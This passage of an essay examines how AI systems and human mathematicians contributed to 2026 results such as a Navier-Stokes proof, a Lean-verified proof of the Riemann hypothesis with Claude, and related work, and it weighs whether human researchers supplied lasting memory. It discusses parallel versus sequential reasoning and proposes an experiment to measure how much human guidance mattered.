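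So unusual ideas do turn up, but they can take many attempts. If a model takes an approach once in a thousand attempts, it needs about a thousand attempts to produce it each time, even before anyone knows whether it works. Telling agents what others have already tried would take fewer attempts. *TIDE* (2026) tested this on agents looking for problems in a workspace or a code repository. Agents that shared nothing kept finding the same couple of problems. Asking later agents to look for less obvious problems helped in one setting, but the group still did worse than a single agent. TIDE's method, which tells an agent what it has already found, did better than either of these approaches.

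Too much discussion has the opposite drawback. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss and write more than 10,000 research proposals, and used a score to estimate how many distinct proposals a set contains. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups in which more agents talked to one another also converged sooner. The score measures how similar the texts are, and nobody carried out the proposals, so some of the lost variety may have been bad ideas.

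### Tasks that need one long chain

For some tasks, short attempts are provably a poor substitute for a long one. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied a task much like tracing a route through a maze. The model receives a jumbled list of connections between points and must say which of two destinations is connected to the start. The simplest version has two separate paths of length L. If each step of reasoning can look up the neighbours of one point, L − 1 lookups always give the answer. With (L − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, the model is right exactly half the time. In tests on existing reasoning models, voting over many chains of reasoning didn't help until the chains reached a minimum length.

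A harder version has a series of junctions with a short way, a long way and a dead end. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers to write only the shortest route, and these models could not see far enough ahead to choose correctly. Their success rate was close to that of a random walker,

1 / (3 · 4^(d−1))

for d stages. That is 1 in 768 for five stages, and every further stage multiplies the number of attempts needed by four. A model trained to explore, back out of dead ends and carry on solved the five-stage task every time. Mirtaheri and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of task. They also found that once a chain is long enough, running more chains can become a better use of computation than lengthening them further.

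Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, make a broader claim about computation. In an easy Sudoku, a solver can fill in many squares independently, so more processors help. In a hard one, each square depends on others, and the solver has to work through them in order. They argue that mathematical reasoning, decisions over time and many physical simulations are like the hard Sudoku. They also cite Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computers. If a fraction s of the work must happen in order, N processors can speed it up by at most

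1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With s = 0.1, 10,000 agents finish less than ten times faster than one. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) argues that order can also matter because some choices are irrevocable and restrict later ones. It proves that fitting such choices into fewer successive layers can make their total number grow exponentially.

These theorems are weaker evidence about discovery than they may seem. The hypothesis concerns the general case, and a particular problem may have a shortcut. Liu and colleagues also say that it applies less directly to problems whose main difficulty is an exponentially large search, and finding an unknown proof is often such a problem. A proof may take 50 steps to write down even though nearly all the work went into routes that failed, and agents can explore those routes in parallel.

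Results on ordinary test problems are mixed, as expected if tasks differ in how many dependent steps they have. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long sequences of simple steps and found that voting among many short answers at each turn helped far less than letting the model reason for the same number of tokens. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found the reverse on school and competition mathematics. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, several separate chains of reasoning were about 22% more accurate than one chain that the researchers kept prompting to continue. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), one long attempt scored 1.3 percentage points higher than eight short ones on one coding test and 1.3 points lower on another.

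Seeing earlier attempts can even make a model do worse. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared independent attempts with attempts in which the model could read its previous ones. Independent attempts did better, mainly because the model tended to copy what it had just read and so explored less. This is the same fixation seen in the incubation experiments, and here starting fresh avoids it.

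Several methods try to combine the advantages of parallel attempts and depth. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) keeps multiple partial solutions and gradually moves computation to the most promising, because committing to one too early can lead to a confident wrong answer. *PaCoRe* (2026) runs many chains of reasoning in parallel, uses a program to reduce their findings to short messages, and starts the next round from those messages. With about two million tokens, a model of only 8 billion weights scored 94.5% on a Harvard-MIT mathematics competition, compared with GPT-5's 93.2%. The model needed training to use the messages, and on coding problems a version without that training gained nothing from the extra computation.

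### Ten thousand agents on Navier-Stokes

OpenAI's Navier-Stokes run followed a similar pattern on a much larger scale. It began on September 1, 2026, after staff heard a rumour about rival work that later led to a dispute over credit. OpenAI set an internal model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of different sizes and could message others in their group.

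The official Navier-Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. Versions A and B state that a smooth flow always stays smooth, in unlimited space or in a repeating pattern. Versions C and D state that it can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI had groups of agents work in parallel, some on A and B and others on C and D, so that no agent had to decide at the start which answer was true. At least half of this search was bound to fail.

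OpenAI had also included some easier problems. One was whether a flow with no outside force acting on it can break down under the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and proved that it can. OpenAI's staff then judged Navier-Stokes the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler result in those agents' prompts.

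The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these on in new prompts. The group that found the solution had received such guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once. When a further trained version of the model became available during the effort, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

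The agents reached a proof of version C, which also gave D, on Saturday, September 5, about 88 hours after the first agent started. The 50 hours on Euler must have overlapped with those 88, because the dates are too close together for one to have followed the other. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

OpenAI counts 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for Navier-Stokes, out of 4.9 million messages and 300 billion tokens for all the problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes an estimate by Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI that the computation cost several million dollars. It also reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy that two human mathematicians had developed.

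The totals average 13 million tokens and 270 messages for each of the 10,000 agents, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so an agent did a good deal of work on its own between messages. But the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ doesn't describe these attempts, because they weren't independent. Agents could build on one another's findings within a group, they shared the Euler result as a starting point, and progress passed between groups through the merged insights. Later work also came from different weights, because the model was switched.

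This makes the run look more like the calculation with saved steps. People could recognise the Euler proof as a valuable step because it settled a famous question close to the one they cared about. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each kind of sharing contributed, since the company has not reported a control group that worked without the merged insights or the Euler result. It would be especially useful to know how far the groups had got before the staff first combined their work.

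The run's length also limits how long a line of reasoning the problem can have needed. At 50 tokens a second, one unbroken chain of reasoning would have reached about 16 million tokens in 88 hours, or eight months of a person's working thought on the previous section's rough scale. Together, the agents wrote the equivalent of more than 5,000 years of such thought. If the internal model ran at roughly that speed, no single line of thought in the run was as long as the seven years Wiles spent, although the agents started from years of human work.

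### When breadth can replace depth

Independent attempts are enough when a single attempt has a realistic chance and a verifier can pick out the success, which can be true even of a famous problem. But such successes are easy to misread. The breadth in OpenAI's October release came from the range of problems attempted. The results show that most of the solved problems were within reach of a single attempt, but they don't show whether a thousand attempts could solve a problem that was not.

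A broad search can do deep work when its agents build on one another's results, but the search is then deep as well as broad. In Anthropic's August campaign on the Riemann zeta function, the 58 agents in the second session got further than the thousand in the first by carrying partial results forward. The two sessions aren't directly comparable, though, because the agents in the first were attempting the full Riemann hypothesis.

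Whether correct steps can be saved also affects how much lasting learning helps. Suppose years of work on a problem raise a researcher's chance of finding each step from 1% to 10%. If every attempt at a five-step solution must start from scratch, this cuts the expected number of attempts from ten billion to 100,000, a factor of 100,000. If each correct step can be saved, it cuts the number only from 500 to 50. A group of frozen models that saves its steps can make up for that tenfold difference by running more agents.

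Many parallel attempts can't replace depth on one line of work where nobody can recognise a good step. Ten thousand agents could propose ten thousand definitions for a new field in an afternoon. Without a way to tell which are worth building on, they would have to develop each one until it led somewhere or failed, and the number of possibilities would multiply at every stage. A researcher who has spent years on the subject may be no faster at thinking of definitions, but she has a better idea of which to keep.

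## Human researchers as the lasting memory

In several of the best-known AI discoveries, a researcher with that kind of judgement worked with the model. One explanation for how far frozen models got in 2026 is that these researchers provided the lasting memory. On this account, the model supplied speed and vast knowledge, while the researcher kept track of the problem between sessions and decided what to keep.

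That work includes four different roles:

- **Holding the question:** remembering for months or years that a problem is open and worth another attempt.
- **Choosing the approach:** knowing which direction looks promising and which ones others have exhausted.
- **Keeping the model going:** starting the next session, or telling a model that wants to stop to carry on.
- **Judging results:** deciding whether something is right, and whether it is worth building on.

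A text file can store a question, and a short program that sends "continue" every hour can keep a model working. Choosing an approach and judging unfinished work are harder to automate, because a person does both using what they learned from earlier attempts. A discovery is good evidence that human memory was needed only if a person did one of these two things and the model could not have.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

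The hypothesis says that the prime numbers never stray too far from their expected pattern, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, puts it. To make this exact, give each whole number n a weight Λ(n), which is log p if n is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise. The sum of these weights up to X,

ψ(X) = Λ(1) + Λ(2) + … + Λ(X)

is close to X. For example, ψ(100) is about 94.0. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the gap between ψ(X) and X never grows much faster than √X.

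As a student, Levent Alpöge secretly planned to work on the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and he tried to learn every tool he might one day recognise in it. By 2026 he was a mathematician at Anthropic and had spent months working with Claude on a wide range of problems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the note in which Alpöge announced the proof.

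By his own account, Alpöge's main contribution was an approach. He knew of a simpler "toy setting" with two quite different ideas, one of them already "new and shocking", and he wanted to combine them. He then guided the work to the right analogous situation. From there, he wrote, "Claude began to leave me in awe".

The argument descends from one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, where the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis was already known. Take an elliptic curve y² = x³ + Ax + B and count its solutions among the remainders after division by a prime p. The count differs from p by at most 2√p, so for p = 101 it lies between 81 and 121. Stepanov's method for proving such bounds builds a polynomial that is zero at every point one wants to count, and zero many times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats. If each of N points is a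 root at least M times, then

N · M ≤ D, so N ≤ D/M

The method works because the multiplicity M can grow large without D growing too large. A root of a polynomial is repeated if the derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no similar test, because there is no obvious way to differentiate a number such as 12.

Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute for multiplicity. The toy setting led them to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift in a chain would imitate one more repetition of a root. For the sum ψ(X), Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand of them. Alpöge thought this proposal would astonish other mathematicians, then added, "what else could it be?" He may have been thinking of Stepanov's setting, where the useful multiplicity is also about the square root of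 the size of the problem.

Alpöge wrote that tens of such moments occurred, though he described only this one. It suggests that he and Claude both helped choose the approach. He chose the region to search, and Claude made at least one decision inside it that he had not expected.

Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced a Stepanov determinant, and ends 41 days later, on November 16, with the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions. Press reports that he guided Claude for months may be right about their collaboration as a whole, but this proof seems to have taken much less time. The work also began with a result from a competitor's AI that Alpöge could recognise as useful.

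So he fits the description of a human memory quite well. He kept the question in mind for years, prepared for it, and saw the value of a new result when it appeared. By the end, though, the detailed state of the work was in the Lean files, and he no longer had the whole proof in his head. He wrote that the argument contained far more mathematics than he had imagined it would need, and that he intended to do his best to understand it.

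### Checking 17 million lines

Those files came in 175,187 modules, averaging about a hundred lines each. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, tested them on the day of the release. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) that every module compiled without errors and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker called nanoda accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes, using 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, accepted the proof's 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. A third hit its default step limit on five modules but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

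A proof checker can also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. The communities also ran the checkers on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

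Software thus took over almost all the work of checking the proof. People had written the checkers and vetted the statement beforehand, but nobody had to follow the argument. One expert told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously.

Understanding the proof took longer. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Within ten days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page explanation, followed by a 45-page outline of the shorter proof.

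The original would fill about 170 large context windows, the rewrite three, and the outline a small fraction of one. Much of the original's length evidently came from poor organisation. A model that could reorganise its work this well during a search would need to remember much less between sessions.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that definition, judging the Riemann proof had barely started when the checkers finished. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the theorem is true either way. But mathematicians decide what to build next from what they understand, and Lean doesn't give them that understanding.

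### How much Alpöge mattered

Quanta Magazine's column concluded that the Riemann proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage was less sure. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) says that Alpöge had perhaps been better than anyone else at getting AI to prove new theorems. Persiflage thought this probably came both from skill and from better models and more computing power, but did not know how much each contributed.

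Sutherland credited people more broadly, which gives Alpöge's own steering a smaller share of the credit. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes his remarks to *Scientific American*, in which he called the proof "a human triumph" and included those who built Lean and language models. He also said that perhaps the most important step was "building a machine that can think".

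Alpöge's account is good evidence that his line of attack started the successful work, but it can't show that Claude would have failed without it. He had expertise, an unusual amount of practice with these models and a job at Anthropic, and the effects of these can't be separated using his record alone. Giving the same model and budget to several other number theorists would help separate them. If most of those researchers failed, Alpöge's particular knowledge would look much more important.

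He also wrote his note from memory, within days of the event, and was plainly delighted with his collaborator. He may have underrated his own small corrections, since experts make these without noticing, or overrated his plan because he remembers having it.

### The years behind Navier-Stokes

The Navier-Stokes result builds on earlier work by two mathematicians who used no AI, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. By 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had found strong evidence from computer simulations that an idealised fluid in a spinning cylinder could develop a singularity, a point where the flow becomes infinitely fast. Most researchers then used similar computational methods, but Martínez-Zoroa used pen-and-paper analysis in his 2021 doctoral thesis. Córdoba, his adviser, joined him in developing the approach, as Quanta Magazine recounts.

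They built a solution from infinitely many layers. Each layer is a well-behaved flow, but together the layers form a cascade that ends in a singularity. By 2023 the pair had used this construction to prove that a version of the Euler equations can break down under an outside force.

The force was the difficulty. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the sum of all of them could be rough, and the Millennium Prize problem requires a smooth one. A simple sum shows how this can happen:

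sin(x) + ½ sin(4x) + ¼ sin(16x) + …

Every term is smooth. Each is half as high as the one before but twice as steep, so the sum has a finite height but no slope at any point. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had to keep the singularity while preventing their layers from adding up to a function like this.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up the problem at that point as a personal project, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Progress was slow for most of a year. They went through the literature and strengthened preliminary results, and eventually produced a singularity with a smooth force in the equations for fluid moving through a porous material. On August 15, 2026, they did the same for the Euler equations, and Lean verified the proof a week later. Buckmaster called the first version, which a model had written, "the most horrendous I have ever read".

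This looks like what the human-memory view predicts. The two men chose a neglected approach, kept at it for a year and carried forward what they learned. But the sudden progress in August has at least two explanations. The year of preliminary results may have brought the Euler equations within reach, or better models may have arrived that could have done the whole job from the beginning. Buckmaster seemed to favour the second explanation, since he thought the real news was that a mathematician and a model could now do all this work in a month.

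OpenAI's 10,000-agent run followed within weeks and also relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy. How the strategy reached the agents is disputed. Buckmaster doubted that a model given only the problem statement would find this route in a few days, since almost nobody else was working on it. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, notes that Buckmaster questioned whether his and Alpöge's private Codex sessions had informed OpenAI's work. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He also says he doesn't know what happened and is accusing no one.

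If the agents worked only from published papers, a frozen model can complete an unfinished human research programme without anyone from that programme taking part. If unpublished drafts reached the model by any route, Buckmaster and Alpöge's year of work still served as part of its memory.

### Encouragement from a non-mathematician

Jarred Sumner played a very different part in raising the proven share of zeta zeros on the critical line. He works at Anthropic and is not a mathematician. According to Anthropic, he asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. After the first session failed, he asked it to try again. His later messages were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself". The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, roughly a working year of human thought.

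Sumner remembered the question during the ten days between sessions and kept the model working, but he could not have told a promising approach from a hopeless one. Claude chose the approaches and recommended that a human number theorist check the result. Alpöge was one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who checked it.

Anthropic thinks encouragement helped Claude get past an initial doubt that it could make progress. Claude's training text comes from decades in which nobody could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and this probably made Claude pessimistic. It was still pessimistic in November, when the proof already existed or soon would. Mowshowitz reports that when the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked about the chance of such an effort succeeding within a 40-day window, Claude said 0.05%.

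A frozen model can't update this sort of belief from its own successes, because each new session starts with the old belief. Sumner could update his because he had seen what recent models could do, and he didn't need to know any number theory to think another attempt was worthwhile. This lasting memory is useful, but a standing instruction in the prompt could replace most of it.

### People who continued from an AI's work

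Partial results also passed from models to people. Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, but the attempt produced a result that Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, then worked on. About three weeks after the announcement, he presented the result to a general mathematical audience at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics. He later confirmed it by a different and more intuitive method, then went further and learned something new about how the primes are distributed, according to Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'*.

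Lamzouri compared Claude to big machines that dig up a treasure at an archaeological site. Human archaeologists work more carefully, he said, because they want to know how the object came to be buried there. Working more slowly himself, Lamzouri read the paper, saw a better way to reach its conclusion and got further results with the new method. Claude's session was over by then, and it would not have returned to the problem without another prompt.

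The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a result from OpenAI's October release, followed a similar course. It excludes zeros from the outer part of the critical strip, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from it. Specialists had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one didn't. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

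Some of those ideas were Radziwiłł's and Dunn's own techniques. Both mathematicians were also among the number theorists who worked out what the proof meant, and by October 19 they were starting to get answers. They did not find the proof first, but their years of work on the subject probably helped them explain it within two weeks.

The quasi-Riemann proof supplied missing connections between old ideas, which suggests that a problem can go unsolved for a long time without needing new concepts. Patel expected this kind of discovery from a system with a memory of nearly everything in print.

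### Results that needed no such person

The cases can now be compared by role:

| Result | Held the question | Chose the approach | Kept the model going | Judged correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge, then also Claude | Presumably Alpöge | Lean |
| Euler equations, August | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Both, following Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Both | Lean |
| Navier-Stokes | OpenAI's staff | Agents, with staff directing effort and combining findings | Software and staff | Lean |
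| Zeros on the critical line | Sumner | Claude | Sumner | Agents, mathematicians and Lean |
| Most results in OpenAI's October release | A list of problems | The model | Nobody after the prompt | Lean for many, mathematicians for others |

In the last two rows, no expert chose the approach, so discovery does not always require an expert who carries understanding from session to session. The October release alone contains hundreds of discoveries made without one.

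People still posed each of those problems and put it on OpenAI's list. But picking a famous open problem takes little lasting memory, since textbooks already list them. If posing or picking a problem counts as supplying the lasting memory, then every mathematician who has worked on a question from a book also relied on someone else's memory.

Published work raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Fields medallist Tim Gowers observed that OpenAI's model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove the unit distance conjecture, but Quanta Magazine reports that he thought no human should be credited with the solution. This seems right, since Wiles also relied on Ribet's theorem and many other people's published results, and nobody concludes from this that he lacked a memory of his own.

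The literature is a lasting memory, and frozen models depend on it heavily. Unlike a guide such as Alpöge, it is available to anyone without the researchers present, but it contains only what they wrote down. The quasi-Riemann proof would presumably have been possible without Radziwiłł and Dunn themselves, since they contributed through their papers. The Riemann proof might not have been possible without Alpöge, even with every published paper available, because the plan to combine two ideas from the toy setting was in Alpöge's head.

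The published record now includes work by machines. OpenAI's announcement of October 6 became the first entry in a timeline that ended with a proof by an Anthropic mathematician and Claude. Neither company's model needed to remember the other's sessions, but somebody had to notice that the announcement mattered for the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge had prepared for years to notice such connections. The theory that unsolved problems prepare people to use chance clues predicts this effect of long preparation.

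### Whether the human role is shrinking

In FunSearch's 2023 work on cap sets, researchers noticed symmetries in the programs and used them to restate the problem. In August 2026, encouragement from a non-mathematician was enough for a major advance on the zeta function, and by October a single prompt was enough for most of several hundred results. Human involvement appears to have declined steadily across these cases, but Alpöge's proof in November seems to have needed an expert again.

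The most likely reason is that the problems got harder. Once models can solve one class of problems alone, experts start using them on a harder one. Human involvement in the most famous results could then stay the same for years, even if models needed less help on any given problem. The famous results alone would not show this change, so researchers have to measure how much guidance successive models need on problems of equal difficulty.

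Disclosure statements give a rough indication of AI use and authors' understanding, but they don't show who had the decisive idea. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose AI contributions, though Johannes Schmitt, a co-author of a widely signed declaration on AI in mathematics, says some authors hide them. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical preprints, requires contributors to state how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand themselves.

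David Holmes, another co-author of the declaration, points out that authorship used to combine several things, including having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility and being able to answer questions. Papers could report these separately, with the prompts attached. Logs would be better still, because a reader could see whether a person rejected a bad direction or merely approved a good one. But even with a complete log, a reader couldn't tell what the model would have done without the person's contribution.

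Anthropic could test this by taking the model that Alpöge used, giving it only papers published by October 6, and running it on the Riemann hypothesis under four conditions. One group of runs would get only the problem. A second would also get encouragement like Sumner's at regular intervals. A third would start with a one-page note describing the toy setting and the two ideas. In the fourth, a number theorist who didn't know the proof would guide the model throughout. The experiment would need the original model, since later models may have trained on the published proof.

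If the model succeeded with encouragement alone, that would mean Alpöge saved time but supplied nothing the model lacked. If it needed the one-page note, his contribution would have been essential but easy to write down, so written memory could in principle supply it. The strongest support for the human-memory view would be if the model succeeded only with a live expert, especially if experts with years of preparation did much better than capable newcomers. Each condition would need many runs, because a single success or failure could easily be luck. That would be expensive for the Riemann hypothesis, but researchers could try the same design on dozens of smaller problems that already have a guided solution.
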